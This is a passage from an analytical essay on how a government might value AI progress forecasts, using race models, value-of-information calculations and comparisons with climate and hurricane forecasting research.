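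Cotra still thinks scientists might agree in time on enough to justify serious technical standards. Current AI systems give them plenty to test, which wasn't true when the arguments about superintelligence were purely theoretical, and rapid progress in AI could also speed up agreement. For a government that acts only on scientific consensus, the value of a forecast depends on how likely scientists are to agree in time. If they have a 30 percent chance of endorsing the forecast before the decision, the 80 percent forecast is worth 0.3 × 6.4, or about 1.9.

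### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A forecast can also do harm through other people's reactions, even if the government uses it perfectly. A single decision-maker can ignore information, but when a forecast is public, the government can't stop rivals from learning from it and acting on it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

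A team values its own success in building AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, µ is 2 and e is 1. What they do depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both take complete precautions. Cutting safety would improve a team's chance of winning, but not by enough to outweigh the added risk.
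- If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half of it. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent.
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can't stay at 0.75, because the weaker one could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.45 and would rather do that than lose. The weaker team gives up only when the stronger one has cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. The risk of disaster is then 70 percent.

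Public information can also be reassuring. If the weaker team's capability were 0.2 instead of 1.2, the stronger team would know it was far ahead and could take full precautions. With private information, it would still run a 25 percent risk.

The next table shows the risk of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, calculated with the formulas from *Racing to the precipice*.

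| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, publishing every team's capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows but safer in the last. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions, and a team that doesn't know its rival's capabilities may do so even when it is well ahead.

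Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where teams don't know their own capabilities was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A forecast of AI progress could therefore increase the danger even if it didn't mention any particular company or country. In the first row, a forecast that showed each team its own capability would raise the risk from 0 to 33 percent.

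In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a state a 57 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95 percent chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

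When luck also affects the outcome, public information is more dangerous than private information only if leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, the benefit of states learning that they are far apart outweighs the danger of their learning that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be decisive when a technology improves on an existing one and developers know what works, and less decisive when success requires searching through many new ideas. Publishing each country's progress could therefore be risky if more computing power reliably produces better AI, but is more likely to help if the next advance depends on an unpredictable discovery.

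A wide gap between the leading state and its rival isn't always safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a lagging state that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford and colleagues' model, a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A government would therefore need to know how hostile its rival was before it could predict the effect of publishing a forecast.

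All of these results are theoretical. The two models that compare public and private information assume that capability is fixed, but a real state that learns it is behind may spend more, steal technology or propose a treaty.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The atomic bomb is a documented case of expectations about a technology changing what a government did. The United States didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty partly explains why the United States put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller had privately urged delay so that scientists could check whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build a bomb, later said he would have done nothing for the project if he had known the Germans would fail.

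AI forecasts could have a similar effect if developers speed up when they expect their rivals to. Suppose the probability of the fast world is 0.2 plus half the probability developers assign to it. Developers currently assign it 0.2, so the true probability is 0.3. If a forecaster publishes 0.3 and developers believe it, the true probability rises to 0.35. If the forecaster then corrects the forecast to 0.35, the true probability rises again, to 0.375. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

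A forecaster who published 0.4 in many such cases would be perfectly calibrated, but would have helped cause the events. For a government that plans to prepare, the increase from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the expected cost from 13 to 16. This loss exceeds the 1.1 the 80 percent forecast was worth to this government. A government that imposes rules now would lose nothing, because in the example the rules remove all the harm.

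Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If a warning persuades governments to slow AI down, the dangerous capability arrives late and the forecaster appears to have been wrong. A funder who judged forecasters only by their accuracy would penalise this one, even though the warning was useful. Some forecasts, like the AI Futures Project's, partly avoid this problem by assuming that nobody slows development much. But if governments or companies do slow it, nobody can check whether those forecasts were right.

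### Companies with something to gain

AI companies have some of the best evidence about their own progress, but they also have reasons to skew their forecasts. A company that predicts early success may find it easier to attract investors and staff. One that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to predict slow progress, or fast progress with little danger.

Suppose a company benefits from appearing close to a breakthrough, so it predicts fast progress 95 percent of the time when progress will be fast and 80 percent of the time when it will be slow. A prediction of fast progress then raises the policymaker's probability of fast progress only from 0.3 to 0.34. A prediction of slow progress, which goes against the company's interest, lowers it from 0.3 to about 0.10.

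These forecasts are worth 1.6 to a government choosing between rules and waiting, and all of that value comes from the 16 percent of cases in which the company predicts slow progress. If the government can also prepare, the forecasts are worth nothing, because preparing is the best choice after either prediction. The calculation requires the government to know whether the company benefits from predicting fast or slow progress. If the company is trying to avoid regulation, the government should discount its reassurances.

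Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters', so a government shouldn't ignore companies altogether. But a company can mislead people without making a false prediction, by publishing forecasts only when they suit it. A government could require developers to submit forecasts on fixed dates, which would remove this choice and gradually build a record it could use to correct for their bias. Independent forecasters may have interests too, particularly if they campaign for a policy or depend on funders who do.

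### How shared forecasts can support agreements

The main reply to the race models is that states may be able to agree not to race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach.

Suppose two states each give the fast world a probability of 0.3, so each expects to lose 30 by waiting. If both impose rules, each loses 20. If only one does, it also falls behind, which raises its loss to 60. Each state would prefer that both impose rules, but doing so is worthwhile for a state only if it is at least 75 percent confident that the other will too, since 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30.

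A private forecast can convince one state that the danger is real, but the state still won't know what its rival believes. If both trust the same forecast, and each knows that the other does, they may become confident enough to act, and each then saves 10. If a state could gain more than 10 by waiting while the other holds back, each would be tempted to break the agreement, so they would also need inspections or penalties.

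In the race models, teams learn how close their rivals are, while in this example states learn how dangerous AI is. An international panel could publish estimates of the danger and share each country's progress only with inspectors. But the two kinds of information can't be separated completely, because a forecast that a dangerous capability is near may also convince states that the race is almost over.

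### Adjusting the estimate

A policymaker can correct the value of a forecast for both problems with a simple formula:

Adjusted value = u × V + R

V is the forecast's value if the policymaker acts on it, u is the probability that they do, and R is the expected benefit of other people's reactions, which is negative if they do harm. R isn't multiplied by u because companies and rival states can react to a published forecast even if the policymaker ignores it.

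The table applies the formula to the 80 percent forecast, for which V is 6.4. The two lowest values of u are the rough rates from the Brazilian experiment, for mayors who attended the session and for all mayors invited. The reactions are invented. In one, developers hurry, which adds 1 to the expected cost. In the other, the forecast supports an agreement that reduces the expected cost by 2.

| Probability of use (u) | Value with no reactions | Value if developers hurry | Value if it supports an agreement |
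|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 6% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

The value of u should be the probability that the policymaker acts on the message that would change the decision. In the choice between rules and waiting, that message is the all-clear, so u is zero for a government that responds only to alarms, however often it reads forecasts. When preparation is an option, the message is the alarm. The formula also assumes that a policymaker who doesn't use the forecast does what they would have done without it. If they might misread it instead, the expected loss from misreading must be subtracted from the total.

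When the probability of use, u, is low, raising it can be worth about as much as improving the forecast. If u is 15 percent, making the forecast perfect would raise its value from about 1.0 to 2.1, before accounting for others' reactions. Doubling u would raise the value to 1.9, and might require only delivering the forecast earlier or meeting with the officials who will draft the decision.

If R is likely to be negative, the government can keep the forecast confidential. This avoids speeding up a race but gives up any help the forecast might have given in reaching an agreement. Secrecy also makes expensive rules harder to defend, because the people who pay for them can't examine the reasons. In the table's example, publishing is better than secrecy if the expected saving from an agreement exceeds the 1 lost when developers hurry.

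## A full estimate, checked against climate and weather forecasting

A government can combine these steps to decide whether to pay for a forecasting programme. Suppose the programme costs $20 million, about 75 times the estimated cost of METR's study at Anthropic, and produces the forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. The government has the same costs and prior as in the running example, and it can prepare. As before, the figures are invented.

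If the government acts on the forecast, it is worth $1.12 billion. But suppose there is only a 25 percent chance that the government acts on an alarm, the one message that would change its decision. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that it would have learned the same thing anyway, since organisations such as METR and the Forecasting Research Institute already publish a lot of their work. The programme is then worth

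$1.12 billion × 0.25 × 0.5 = $140 million

or seven times its cost. With the same two adjustments, other governments get very different results.

| Government | Value of the forecast if the government acts on it | Value of the programme | Multiple of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, with preparation | $1,120 million | $140 million | 7 |
| Running example, without preparation | $6,400 million | $800 million | 40 |
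| Least worried (loss of 30), with preparation | $160 million | $20 million | 1 |
| Most worried (loss of 1,000), with preparation | $2,720 million | $340 million | 17 |

In the second row, the unprepared government gets more from the forecast only because it starts from a much worse position, so its larger gain isn't a reason to avoid preparing.

Although the programme's expected benefit is seven times its cost, it would probably change nothing, and it could make things worse. It makes a difference only if the team raises an alarm, the government acts on it, and the government wouldn't have known otherwise. The chance of all three is 0.38 × 0.25 × 0.5, or just under 5 percent. This includes a 3 percent chance of a correct alarm, which saves $14 billion, and a 1.75 percent chance of a false one, which wastes $16 billion. Subtracting the expected waste from the expected saving gives the $140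 million (0.03 × 14 − 0.0175 × 16 = 0.14).

### Which assumption matters most

The simplest way to see how much each assumption affects the estimate is to change one at a time. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a study of climate policy, does something similar. It fixes one source of uncertainty, such as the damage from warming, at its central estimate and checks how the recommended policy changes.

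| Assumption | Central value | Range tested | Value of the programme as a multiple of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions of developers and rival states | None | From adding 1 to the expected cost to removing 2 | −18 to 57 |
| Loss in the fast world | 100 | 30 to 1,000 | 1 to 42 |
| Chance that a prepared government recognises the fast world in time | 100% | 80% to 100% | 7 to 28 |
| Prior probability of the fast world | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 25 |
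| Accuracy of the forecast | 80% | 70% to 90% | 0 to 20 |
| Chance that the government acts on the forecast | 25% | 6% to 50% | 1.7 to 14 |
| Chance that the information wouldn't have arrived anyway | 50% | 20% to 80% | 2.8 to 11 |

The estimate depends most on how other people react, and their reactions are the only factor that can make it negative. If publication led developers to hurry enough to raise the expected cost by $280 million, or about 2 percent, the programme's whole benefit would disappear.

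When the size of the loss is varied, the programme is worth the most, 42 times its cost, at a loss of about 333, because preparing and imposing rules are then equally good without a forecast. Testing only the least and most worried governments would give a range of 1 to 17 and miss this peak. When the prior is varied, the value is instead lowest in the middle of the range. The programme is worth about 10 times its cost at a prior of 0.1 and 25 times at 0.5, but nothing at 0.2, where preparing is the best choice after either message. An analyst therefore has to test values in the middle of each range as well as at the ends.

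This ranking depends partly on how wide a range was chosen for each assumption. Another test is how far each assumption could fall before the programme stopped being worth its cost. The chance that the government acts could fall from 25 percent to under 4 percent, and the chance that the information wouldn't have arrived anyway could fall from 50 to about 7 percent. But accuracy could fall only from 80 to 74 percent, and the prior only from 0.3 to 0.23. The ministry should therefore check the team's record and its own prior before debating whether officials will read the reports.

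### Reporting a range

A single figure of $140 million doesn't show any of this. A budget paper could instead give three cases and the probability of each.

| | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Chance that the government acts | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that the information wouldn't have arrived anyway | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Value of the programme | $16 million | $140 million | $660 million |
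| Multiple of its cost | 0.8 | 7 | 33 |

If the low and high cases each have a probability of 25 percent, the average is about $240 million. This is well above the central case because the high case is much further from it than the low case is. The paper could then report that the programme is worth about 12 times its cost on average, with a one in four chance that it isn't worth paying for.

The low case sets all three assumptions low, which is reasonable if they tend to be low together, as they might if officials ignore forecasters with poor records. If they were independent, results this extreme would be much rarer. Reactions need a separate line because they could reverse the sign of the result and nobody has a good estimate of them.

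The ministry also has to compare the programme with other uses of the money, such as better monitoring. In the earlier example, raising the chance of recognising the fast world from 80 to 100 percent was worth $4.2 billion. If spending $20 million on monitoring achieved even a small part of that increase, it could be a better investment than the programme.

### Climate research: billions or trillions?

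Economists have made estimates like this for climate change since at least the 1990s. Climate change is similar to AI in that the danger is uncertain, the policies are expensive, and the evidence takes a long time to arrive.

Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, estimated that resolving uncertainty about the economics of global warming is worth $1 billion to $2 billion for each year sooner it happens. They used a probabilistic model and five methods. Resolving the two most important unknowns, the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions, would provide 75 percent of the value.

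Later estimates are in the trillions. In *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response*, Hope (2015) valued research on how much the planet warms over 70 years if the carbon dioxide concentration rises by 1 percent a year. The traditional range for this warming is 1 to 2.8°C. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), halving that range would be worth $10.3 trillion if it happened in time to adjust emissions by 2020, or $9.7 trillion if in time for 2030.

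*Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) estimates the value of a proposed set of more accurate climate satellites. In its model, the world continues with business as usual until satellites show with 95 percent confidence that the planet is warming by at least 0.2°C per decade, then switches to whichever of four emissions paths looks best. The error in a measured trend shrinks with the 3/2 power of the observation time, so doubling that time makes the error about 2.8 times smaller. More accurate satellites reach the required confidence sooner. If the climate were extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, for example, the existing satellites would trigger the switch in 2040 and the new ones in 2035.

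| Estimate | What people learn | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Popp | The uncertain quantities in their model, one year sooner | $1–2 billion |
| Hope | The response of temperature to carbon dioxide, with half the uncertainty | $10.3 trillion by 2020, $9.7 trillion by 2030 |
| Cooke and colleagues | The rate of warming, sooner than with existing satellites | $16.7 trillion, $9.0 trillion or $1.07 trillion at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% or 5% |

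Part of the gap arises because Nordhaus and Popp give a value per year and the others give totals. Hope estimates that a ten-year delay would cost $0.6 trillion, or $60 billion a year, which is 30 to 60 times Nordhaus and Popp's figure rather than several thousand times. In earlier work that counted only avoided damage, Cooke and some of the same colleagues put the loss from each year of delay at $250 billion, which they said was about 30 times the cost of tripling the world's investment in climate observations.

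The discount rate also explains a lot. In the satellite study, raising it from 2.5 to 5 percent divides the value by almost 16, because most of the damage from warming is far in the future while the cost of cutting emissions comes sooner.

The satellites also look valuable because, in the model, nobody cuts emissions until the proof arrives, although cutting them is usually worthwhile. Part of their estimated value therefore comes from ending a delay that a government acting on expected costs probably wouldn't have allowed. For the same reason, a study was worth more than twice as much to the slow-moving policymaker described earlier as to one who used the right threshold. An AI estimate can be inflated in the same way if it assumes that the government will do nothing until a forecast arrives.

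These estimates also depend on how the world responds. Hope says the value will be realised only if the world adjusts its emissions appropriately, though he thinks better information could still help people who don't respond in the best way. Cooke and colleagues calculated the value if the world always switches to one fixed emissions path. With very steep emissions cuts and a 5 percent discount rate, the better satellites are worth minus $1.2 trillion, because they bring forward a policy that costs more than it saves. Letting the world choose its path after the evidence arrives removes this danger. At a 3 percent discount rate, it also raises the satellites' value to $9.0 trillion, compared with $8.3 trillion for the best single path.

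These figures come from models of decisions that are made only once, so none of them has been checked against what happened. Weather forecasts offer a better test because people act on them repeatedly.

### What hurricane forecasts have saved

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They reconstructed the official forecasts for the three days before each landfall and compared them with the actual wind in each county. They could then compare places that had similar winds and rain but different forecast errors.

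Governments responded to the forecasts. A county forecast to have winds above 30 metres per second, close to hurricane force, received $36 million more in federal money for protective work than one forecast to have almost no wind. When the forecast wind speed was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, damage in the county was more than $220 million higher than after an accurate forecast, and federal recovery spending was over $20 million higher.

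To value better forecasts, Molina and Rudik also had to allow for what people spend on protecting themselves, and nobody records most of that. They derived a formula that doesn't need it:

Value of a small improvement = 2σβ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecast's error, and β is the increase in damage and recovery costs per unit of squared error. The formula leaves out spending on protection because it assumes that people choose it well. The last dollar spent then prevents exactly a dollar of damage, so spending slightly more or less doesn't change the total. With an average σ of 1.4 metres per second and a β of about $5.5 million, the value is 2 × 1.4 × 5.5, or roughly $15 million per county and hurricane for each metre per second by which σ falls. All of this value comes from counties that had hurricane-force winds.

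Before 2007, errors in wind forecasts were falling by about 0.4 percent a year. That year, the US weather agency started a programme to improve hurricane forecasts, and errors then fell by about 3 percent a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress reduced the total cost of later hurricanes by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per hurricane, compared with the old rate of improvement. The programme's budget from 2009 to 2019 was about $250 million, so the saving from one average hurricane was about eight times that. (Molina and Rudik put it at more than ten times, which doesn't match their own budget figure.) Better satellites and other instruments also improved the forecasts, so the programme may not account for all of the faster progress.

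The estimate has changed a lot between drafts. In 2022, Molina and Rudik estimated that improvements since 2009 had reduced costs by 5 percent, worth hundreds of millions of dollars per hurricane. Their 2024 draft, which looked only at major hurricanes, gave 19 percent and $5 billion. The $2 billion figure is from the February 2026 revision. These estimates changed this much even though they were based on thousands of county records, so an AI estimate based on invented or guessed inputs needs a much wider range.

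Everyday forecasts can also save lives. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compared next-day temperature forecasts with all recorded deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017. More people died when the forecast was too mild, but forecasts that were too extreme didn't reduce deaths. Making forecasts 50 percent more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year.

Shrader and colleagues estimate the net value at $2.1 billion a year after allowing for what people give up when they act on a forecast. That is only about a tenth of the monetary value of the lives saved. The gap is smaller in the running example. When preparation is available, acting on the forecast's correct alarms saves $3.4 billion on average, but acting on its false alarms wastes $2.2 billion, which leaves the $1.1 billion used above. Counting only the harm averted would make the programme look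 three times as valuable as it is.

### Could anyone measure this for AI?

Researchers can measure the value of hurricane forecasts because hurricanes recur. Molina and Rudik studied 31 storms and had more than 95,000 records, each covering one county in one hurricane. The counties that received good forecasts show what would probably have happened in the others if their forecasts had been good too. A dangerous AI capability arrives for the first time only once, and no second country will go through the same event with a worse forecast, so researchers can't make the same comparison.

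Weather researchers can also observe whether people respond to forecasts. Federal spending changes with the wind forecast, and Shrader and colleagues found that electricity use and how people spend their time change with the temperature forecast. For AI policy, the 25 percent chance that the government acts is a guess, and the best evidence for it is about Brazilian mayors and reminder letters.

Long-range AI forecasts also have no track record comparable to that of weather forecasts. The US National Weather Service issues around 1.5 million forecasts a year and soon learns whether each was right, so its users have a good idea of how far to trust it. Molina and Rudik's formula assumes that people know how large the forecast errors usually are.

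Weather studies also can't show how developers and rival states might react to a published forecast, because hurricanes don't respond to forecasts. In the estimate above, those reactions mattered more than anything else.

Some of the findings should still apply. Better hurricane forecasts were worth nothing in counties with weaker winds, where people had little to protect themselves against, so most of the value of AI forecasts to a ministry should come from a few dangerous cases. Underestimates also did far more harm than overestimates, though Molina and Rudik warn against deliberately inflating forecasts because people may stop trusting them.

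The hurricane estimate is also a rough check on the example. The 80 percent forecast reduces the prepared government's expected cost by about 9 percent if the government acts on it, and by 1 percent after the two adjustments. Both reductions are smaller than the 19 percent estimated for hurricanes, so the example at least doesn't depend on AI forecasts being unusually useful.

A government could probably get closer to measuring the value of AI forecasts by starting with smaller questions that recur. For example, thousands of organisations face cyberattacks every month. If an agency sent forecasts of new AI-assisted attacks to some of them before others, it could compare the two groups' losses, much as Molina and Rudik compared counties. The result would show whether people act on AI forecasts and what they gain by doing so, though not what a forecast of AGI is worth.

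### Dates or harms?

In the study by Nordhaus and Popp, most of the value came from learning about climate damage and the cost of policy. If the same holds for AI, governments should pay for research on its harms and the cost of regulating it before they pay for better timelines.

The standard way to test this kind of claim in health economics is to calculate the value of perfect information for one question at a time. *Early economic evaluation of chelation therapy in kidney transplant recipients* does this for a treatment that removes lead from the body. Learning the answer to every question would be worth €5,081 per patient. Learning only the chances that patients lose the transplant or die would be worth €4,542, and learning only the chance that they lose the transplant would be worth €4,095. The separate values can't be added up, because one answer often makes another less useful.

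The next table does the same for the running example with preparation available. In both columns, the harm in the fast world averages 100 and the rules cost 20 on average. In the first column, the harm is equally likely to be 40 or 160, and the rules are equally likely to cost 5 or 35. In the second, the harm has a 90 percent chance of being 10 and a 10 percent chance of being 910, while the rules have a 90 percent chance of costing 5 and a 10 percent chance of costing 155. Preparation still leaves a tenth of the harm.

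| What the government learns for certain | Value if harm and cost are moderately uncertain | Value if they are very uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the world is fast | 7 | 7 |
| The size of the harm | 0 | 8.3 |
| The cost of the rules | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| The harm and the cost | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Everything | 7 | 10.9 |

The climate result holds with great uncertainty but not with moderate uncertainty. With moderate uncertainty, preparing is the best choice whether the harm is 40 or 160, so learning the harm doesn't change the decision, and learning whether the world is fast provides all the value of learning everything. With great uncertainty, learning the harm and the cost provides 83 percent of that value, compared with 64 percent for learning whether the world is fast.

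The second column may be closer to reality for the worst harms, because disagreement about dates alone can hardly explain the huge gap between the worried experts and the superforecasters on the risk of extinction. For more familiar harms, such as job losses in a single occupation, the first column is probably the better guide.

These values assume perfect information, and a real study of the harm might not be accurate enough to use. Suppose a study reports whether the harm is 10 or 910 and is right 80 percent of the time. Even in the second column, it is worth only 0.5, because a large harm is unlikely and most of the study's warnings would therefore be false. The 80 percent forecast of whether the world is fast is worth more than twice as much. If both were right 90 percent of the time, the study would be worth 4.2 and the forecast 3.2.

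Climate scientists can measure some of the damage from past warming. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so 90 percent accuracy may be out of reach for the harm that people disagree about most. The cost of rules is much easier to study, since a government can ask developers what they spend to comply with existing laws and check their accounts. A ministry with $20 million could pay for that study first and still have most of the money left for forecasts.
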